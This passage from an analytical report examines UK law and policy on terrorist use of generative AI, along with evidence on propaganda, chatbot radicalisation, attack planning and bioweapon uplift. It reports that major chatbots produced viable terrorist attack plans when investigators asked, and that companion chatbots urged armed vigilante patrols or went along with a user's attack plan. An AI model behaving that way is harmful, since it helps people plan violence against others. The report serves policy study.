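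Hall found a precedent in section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which criminalises making, adapting or supplying hacking tools for use in computer crime. Prosecutors do not have to link the toolmaker to a particular hacker. An equivalent offence for terrorist chatbots would avoid the closed-loop problem, but Hall had trouble defining it. If the offence covered anyone who intended a program to produce terrorist statements, it could catch a satirist. It could even catch the maker of a popular general model, because English law can treat virtual certainty as intention, and the maker can be virtually certain that one of millions of users will misuse the model.

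Limiting the offence to programs designed for terrorist content would protect both of them, but Hall foresaw "immense difficulties" in proving such a design, because the legal definition of that content is so narrow. He therefore preferred an offence covering programs "specifically designed to stir up hatred on the grounds of race, religion or sexuality". His formal recommendation leaves out sexuality and adds possession, asking the government only to "consider" a law against creating or possessing programs meant to stir up hatred on racial or religious grounds.

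Hall argued that hatred of Jews, Muslims, Black people or gay people probably lies behind most terrorist propaganda, and that the terrorist label should be kept for people who need special supervision. Both points are reasonable, but his proposed offence, like the one Yvette Cooper proposed in 2023, is limited because it depends on what the maker designed the program to do. Chail's companion app was, in Hall's words, "trained up as a virtual girlfriend", so the offence would not have applied to the one case he could cite.

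He also wanted Parliament to simplify the Serious Crime Act. The Act covers people who intend to help a crime and, for some crimes, people who believe they are helping without intending to. The belief-based offence excludes sections 1 and 2 of the Terrorism Act 2006 but includes section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000. So it is a crime to build a model for writing bomb manuals believing that somebody will use it, but not to build one for encouraging terrorism with the same belief.

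### Necessity and free speech

Hall set out a case against legislating, which he called plausible but did not adopt as his conclusion. It holds that AI may be just another technology for terrorists to exploit, like vans, and that the lack of AI-enabled attacks may mean the issue is overblown. The phrase "purely theoretical" is part of this case in the annex, but Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’* presents it in the headline as Hall's assessment of the threat. Hall accepted that many culprits would be overseas, and that fear of prosecution might drive researchers and investors away from Britain.

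His main answer was that the internet had changed terrorism years before Parliament passed the Online Safety Act. He also thought a criminal offence would make clear to technology companies that terrorist chatbots should not be on public sale, even if prosecutors seldom used it. He was arguing for being prepared and did not claim to have evidence of an existing problem. He knew of no chatbot designed to radicalise people for terrorism. His position had softened since his *Telegraph* article, headlined "New terror laws needed".

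On free speech, Hall gave the example of Darren Osborne, who murdered a Muslim worshipper in London in 2017 after becoming obsessed with a BBC programme about grooming gangs. Hall thought it right that the BBC was not liable, because broadcasters should not have to censor themselves in case a viewer turns violent. AI helps people with poor literacy or learning difficulties to express themselves, but he doubted that the "purely synthetic ramblings of bots" deserved the same protection as human speech. To protect free speech, he relied mainly on keeping any new offence narrow, and he advised against extending section 1 to private communications.

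### The government's reply and the law since

Shabana Mahmood, by then Home Secretary, replied in December 2025 in *Response to the 2023 annual report* (2025). She noted Hall's conclusion that existing law was generally sufficient where somebody intends to use generative AI for terrorism. Hall had reached that conclusion about help with attacks, but he had also written that the law would "rarely if at all" allow the prosecution of a person who trained or distributed a chatbot. Mahmood did acknowledge "practical challenges" in applying terrorism law to developers and data engineers. Her department was already considering how to legislate as part of wider plans for AI, and she agreed to include his recommendation in that work.

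*The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (Hall, 2026) lists the recommendation as accepted. Hall had only asked the government to consider a new offence, so Mahmood could accept the recommendation without promising one. None of the report's nine new recommendations concerned AI, but Hall planned to devote his final annual report to the digital side of terrorism, where "slow law lags behind fast tech".

On 18 March 2026 the House of Lords voted to add a chatbot offence to the Crime and Policing Bill, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). People who developed or supplied chatbots that produced certain content, including content promoting terrorism, would have faced up to five years in prison. Companies would have had to assess and deal with the risks before releasing a chatbot in the UK. The offence went well beyond Hall's proposal because it could apply to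 a company that had never meant its product to promote terrorism. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act.

The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April. In June, RPC still described the Lords' offence as a matter for the Commons, so its article does not show what happened to the offence. The Act did allow ministers to take the approach they preferred. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* describes powers to impose duties like those that social media and search companies already have over illegal content. In *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, the law firm Stephenson Harwood expected the government to use its new powers to regulate AI through secondary legislation, which ministers can make without a new Act.

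*The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for MPs (Woodhouse, 2026), still described the Act in October 2026 as applying to search engines and to services where users share content with one another. A private conversation with a chatbot does not fit easily into either group. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* reports concern that some AI systems are outside the Online Safety Act, although Ofcom had indicated that the Act probably already covered AI-generated content.

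Extending the Online Safety Act to every chatbot might not close the gap Hall identified, because, as he had warned, the Act's definition of terrorism content is "parasitic on terrorism legislation". If a chatbot's private praise of a banned group breaks no terrorism law, a company may have no duty to prevent it. One rule in the Act may help. For content made by a bot, the relevant state of mind is that of the person assumed to control the bot.

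Parliament did accept the principle of Hall's tool offence for child sexual abuse images. Osborne Clarke reports that the 2026 Act makes it a crime to make or supply AI models optimised to create them. That offence is easier to define than one for terrorism, because the images are illegal whoever sees them, while a terrorist statement is often criminal only because of its likely effect on an audience.

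### New people, the same strategy

Dan Jarvis, who had asked Tugendhat in 2023 whether the government would prohibit chatbots that encouraged terrorism, became Security Minister in July 2024. Mahmood, rather than Jarvis, formally answered Hall's proposal. In *Counter-terrorism*, a September 2025 written answer about rural councils, Jarvis (2025) told an MP that the delivery of CONTEST was under "constant review" and referred to future versions without giving a date. *Former Para appointed new UK Defence Secretary* (Thomas, 2026) reported his promotion in June 2026, but he was back as Security Minister the following month. That November he defended the state's surveillance powers at a London conference, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026).

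The 2023 edition of CONTEST appears to have still been current in December 2026. The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026), from August, still describes Prevent as one of the strategy's four pillars. Mahmood's letter to Hall had also repeated the 2023 line that advances in technology bring "both opportunity and risk".

Rupert Jones took over from Hall on 23 November 2026, according to the Home Office's *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed* (2026). Jones is a former judge who specialised in national security and the proceeds of crime and sat on the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In his statement, he called terrorism law "an evolving area" but did not mention AI. After the handover, the website of the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation carried a call for evidence for a government-commissioned review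 of section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2006, the offence of encouraging terrorism.

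## How far the strategy's warnings about AI have come true

By December 2026 there was evidence for most of what the Home Office had predicted in paragraph 48. Supporters of terrorist groups were making propaganda with AI, and attackers in several countries had consulted chatbots before their attacks. There was much less evidence that a chatbot had turned anyone into a terrorist.

### Propaganda

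After the attack on a Russian concert venue in March 2024, a platform linked to Islamic State carried a video of an AI-generated newsreader in a helmet and combat fatigues. Supporters of the group had created the newsreader for a series called News Harvest, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026).

Two researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that counters online threats, found that supporters of Islamic State and of right-wing groups regularly discussed how to use AI. According to *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, some Telegram channels were devoted to the subject, and extremists shared prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

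The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2025) cited a report that Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) used AI for the more mundane work of editing videos and written messages. GNET described terrorist use of AI in Africa as emerging, "with little sophistication".

The Home Office was therefore right that terrorists would create propaganda with AI. These examples do not show how much of their propaganda they now make with it, or whether it wins them more recruits. Less evidence supports the prediction that AI would amplify propaganda. Farah Pandith, an extremism specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, put more emphasis on the algorithms that choose what young people see online, which spread both human-made and AI-generated material.

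Terrorists also have a reason to be wary of synthetic material, because much of their propaganda depends on footage of real violence, and a follower who spots one fake may doubt the rest. News Harvest largely avoids this problem because its synthetic newsreader only presents the news and isn't meant as evidence for it.

### Companions and radicalisation

In *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, Allen (2025) tried several characters on Character.AI, the site Jonathan Hall had used for his experiment. One imitated Julius Evola, a philosopher who called himself a "superfascist", and recommended an Australian neo-Nazi network as a place to start. Another, based on a far-right meme, disapproved of violence but praised the neo-Nazi Nordic Resistance Movement. A third, with a name adapted from the Christchurch attacker's, said it was a thermal camera from the future.

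The first two characters pointed Allen towards real organisations, which makes them more worrying than a bot that only glorifies a dead leader. But Allen called terrorist chatbots "more a spectre than a reality". His essay describes only a handful of conversations, and he had no evidence that genuine extremists had created any of the characters. He also noted that a user must find such a character and keep talking to it, since it cannot yet seek out recruits.

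The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, published further tests in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026). Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes two of the conversations. Arya, a chatbot from the far-right platform Gab, responded to fears about migrant crime by saying "Arm your household now" and proposing a patrol of "trusted White men". Nomi, a companion chatbot, gradually yielded on feminism over ten exchanges and eventually promised to stop defending it.

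Arya urged the user on, while Nomi came to share the user's view, much as Jaswant Singh Chail's AI companion had gone along with his plan. Hall's proposed offence might cover a chatbot like Arya, but not one like Nomi. ISD's research also suggested that chatbots could help disrupt extremist beliefs.

None of these tests shows that a chatbot has radicalised a real user. In December 2025 Allen knew of one confirmed case of a chatbot aiding somebody's self-radicalisation towards political violence, Chail's, and a possible second case still before the French courts. Chail's case is weak evidence that the chatbot was the cause, since he had his plan before he used the app. By mid-2025 people had downloaded companion apps more than 220 million times, according to *Lone-Actor Terrorism In The Age Of Relational Machines*. One confirmed case among so many downloads suggests that the effect is rare,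 though others may have gone unnoticed in private conversations.

A later GNET article claims more broadly that ordinary chatbots can shape a person's grievances and intentions with no extremist directing them. Its cases include a bombing in Las Vegas, a school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, and the bombing of a clinic in Palm Springs, California. Allen had listed the same three attacks as examples of planning with AI, not as radicalisation. To settle whether chatbots radicalised the attackers, investigators would have to establish what each one believed before the conversations began, as the court did with Chail.

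### Instructions and attack planning

By the end of 2025, Chail was no longer the only person known to have discussed an attack with a chatbot. Besides the three attacks in the United States and Finland, Allen listed a foiled plot in Singapore and an attempted knife attack on Israeli police. In these cases people had used AI to research explosives or for other parts of their planning.

Evidence published by UK Parliament lists four attacks in the first half of 2025 in which AI played a role, adding the January attack in New Orleans to the two American bombings and the Finnish stabbing. The count is rough because it groups planning, capability and radicalisation together, and because it dates the stabbing to July, which would fall outside that period. None of the attacks on either list took place in Britain.

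The main public evidence for Britain comes from MI5. In October 2025 its Director General, Ken McCallum, said that would-be terrorists "already try to harness AI" for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance of targets. He also said that MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage attack plots since the start of 2020, but did not say how many had involved AI (McCallum, 2025, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*).

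A year later the head of MI5 was slightly more definite. MI5 had caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). On both occasions he described attempts, and neither account includes a case in which AI made an attack more deadly. CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) quotes him as saying that "comparatively low sophistication actors may have a capability uplift" if governments did not put effective guardrails in place. That is close to the Home Office's claim that terrorism could become more sophisticated with less effort, and three years after the strategy he was still presenting it as a possibility.

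An intelligence agency also benefits from being thought necessary. Adler (2026), who worked alongside MI5 on and off for 20 years, observed in *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat* that the agency has to survive "in a cutthroat public spending environment". This is a reason to want figures from MI5, though it does not show that McCallum exaggerated. He himself warned in 2025 about hype and scaremongering.

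McCallum announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5 in the 2026 speech. *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reports that the centre brings together experts from several bodies and is meant to "separate the bluster from the realities". It fills a gap that the 2023 strategy had left more than three years earlier.

Paragraph 48 also predicted that terrorists would use AI to commit attacks. McCallum said in 2026 that AI-enabled drones added "a new twist", which leaves it unclear whether MI5 had found terrorists with such drones or only expected to. The evidence on cyberattacks goes against the prediction. Pool Re's *Annual Terrorism Threat Report 2025*, published in January 2026, described the chance that any terrorist could mount a significant cyberattack in the UK as "remote". Pool Re is the country's terrorism reinsurer, so it has a commercial reason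 to take such risks seriously.

On 18 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes the finding, which supports what Suella Braverman told MPs in 2023 about how easily people could get past safeguards. The finding does not show how often terrorists ask chatbots for such plans, or whether they could carry them out.

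### Boko Haram

Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who had studied Boko Haram for almost a decade, held 57 face-to-face interviews in north-east Nigeria with 27 former members who had used AI while in the group. They came from both main factions, ISWAP and the rival group usually called Boko Haram. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both factions had used AI for help with weapons, planning, keeping their operations secret and reviewing missions.

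Juelich told AFP that the factions had "really institutionalised" AI, with dedicated units and training in how to use chatbots, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. The New York Times described one case in which fighters who had failed to get into a military base asked AI for help before trying again. In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), a former fighter said AI was appealing because it "gives you accuracy", whereas "trial and error can kill you".

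This is the strongest evidence yet that a terrorist organisation has used AI for fighting as well as publicity. Earlier assessments were too low because researchers had mostly relied on what militants posted in forums and Telegram groups, as France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) explains, and propaganda is far easier to see there than military planning. Juelich's interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, according to ADF, a magazine on African security, so the practices they described were already under way when GNET found little sophistication in June 2025. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, said the interviews supported his own early findings.

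The study has limits. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, who were probably more likely than ordinary fighters to use AI. They could say that AI had helped, but not what would have happened without it. Their accounts are also hard to apply to Britain, because Boko Haram could organise training and pass on what it learned, while attackers in Britain are mostly self-directed and have nobody to teach them.

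### Biological weapons

By 2026, McCallum's greatest concern about the misuse of AI was that terrorists could use it to develop biological weapons, which the Home Office did not mention in paragraph 48. He added that this potential had not yet been realised. Pool Re saw only a "remote chance" that any terrorist could carry out a sophisticated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, because the materials are so difficult to obtain, produce and deliver.

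*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on whether AI lowers those barriers, conducted in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous content, were off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people assessing the samples did not know which group each came from.

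On the main measure, completing all three core tasks, four of the 77 participants with AI succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Its members also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

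The result is reassuring about what novices could do with the AI of mid-2025, but it does not rule out that AI gave them real help. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out some of the steps a terrorist would have to take, such as finding materials and setting up a laboratory. Most importantly, the models available in December 2026 are much stronger than the ones in the trial, and people have had more practice with them. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

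### What is left of the sceptics' case

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that many claims about AI and terrorism rest on worst-case scenarios rather than demonstrated use, and that AI's effect is likely to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

Juelich's interviews and the attacks of 2025 have weakened the first half of that argument, since there is now plenty of demonstrated use. Security worries have not kept terrorists away from AI either, even though a commercial chatbot may keep a record that police can later obtain. Boko Haram turned to AI for advice on secrecy, and the extremists Moonshot watched shared links to their own chatbot conversations.

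The second half has held up better. A person who attacks with a knife has little need for a chatbot. In the biology trial, novices using a search engine and instructional videos did about as well on the main measure as those using AI. Older tools are least adequate when something goes wrong and the user needs an answer to a specific problem, and former Boko Haram members described using AI for such problems.

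### AI in threat detection

The Home Office had also forecast that AI could radically speed up threat detection. McCallum said in 2025 that MI5 already used AI, for example, to search the images it had collected for the one with a gun in it, and to search large volumes of suspects' messages for a phrase that revealed an assassination plot. He said such tools were making MI5 "more effective and more efficient".

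Both tasks suit software and would take an officer a long time. But McCallum gave no figures for the time saved, the threats found or the false alarms raised, so the public cannot judge whether the change has been radical. His examples also involve material MI5 has already collected, often from people it already suspects. AI of this kind speeds up an investigation once there is something to search, but does less to find a lone attacker whom nobody has noticed.

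Chatbots may have made that attacker harder to find. GNET identifies a "critical detection gap" in the attacks of 2025 and 2026, whose perpetrators had talked to general-purpose AI systems. When such conversations are private, the company running the chatbot may be the only outsider able to notice a warning sign.
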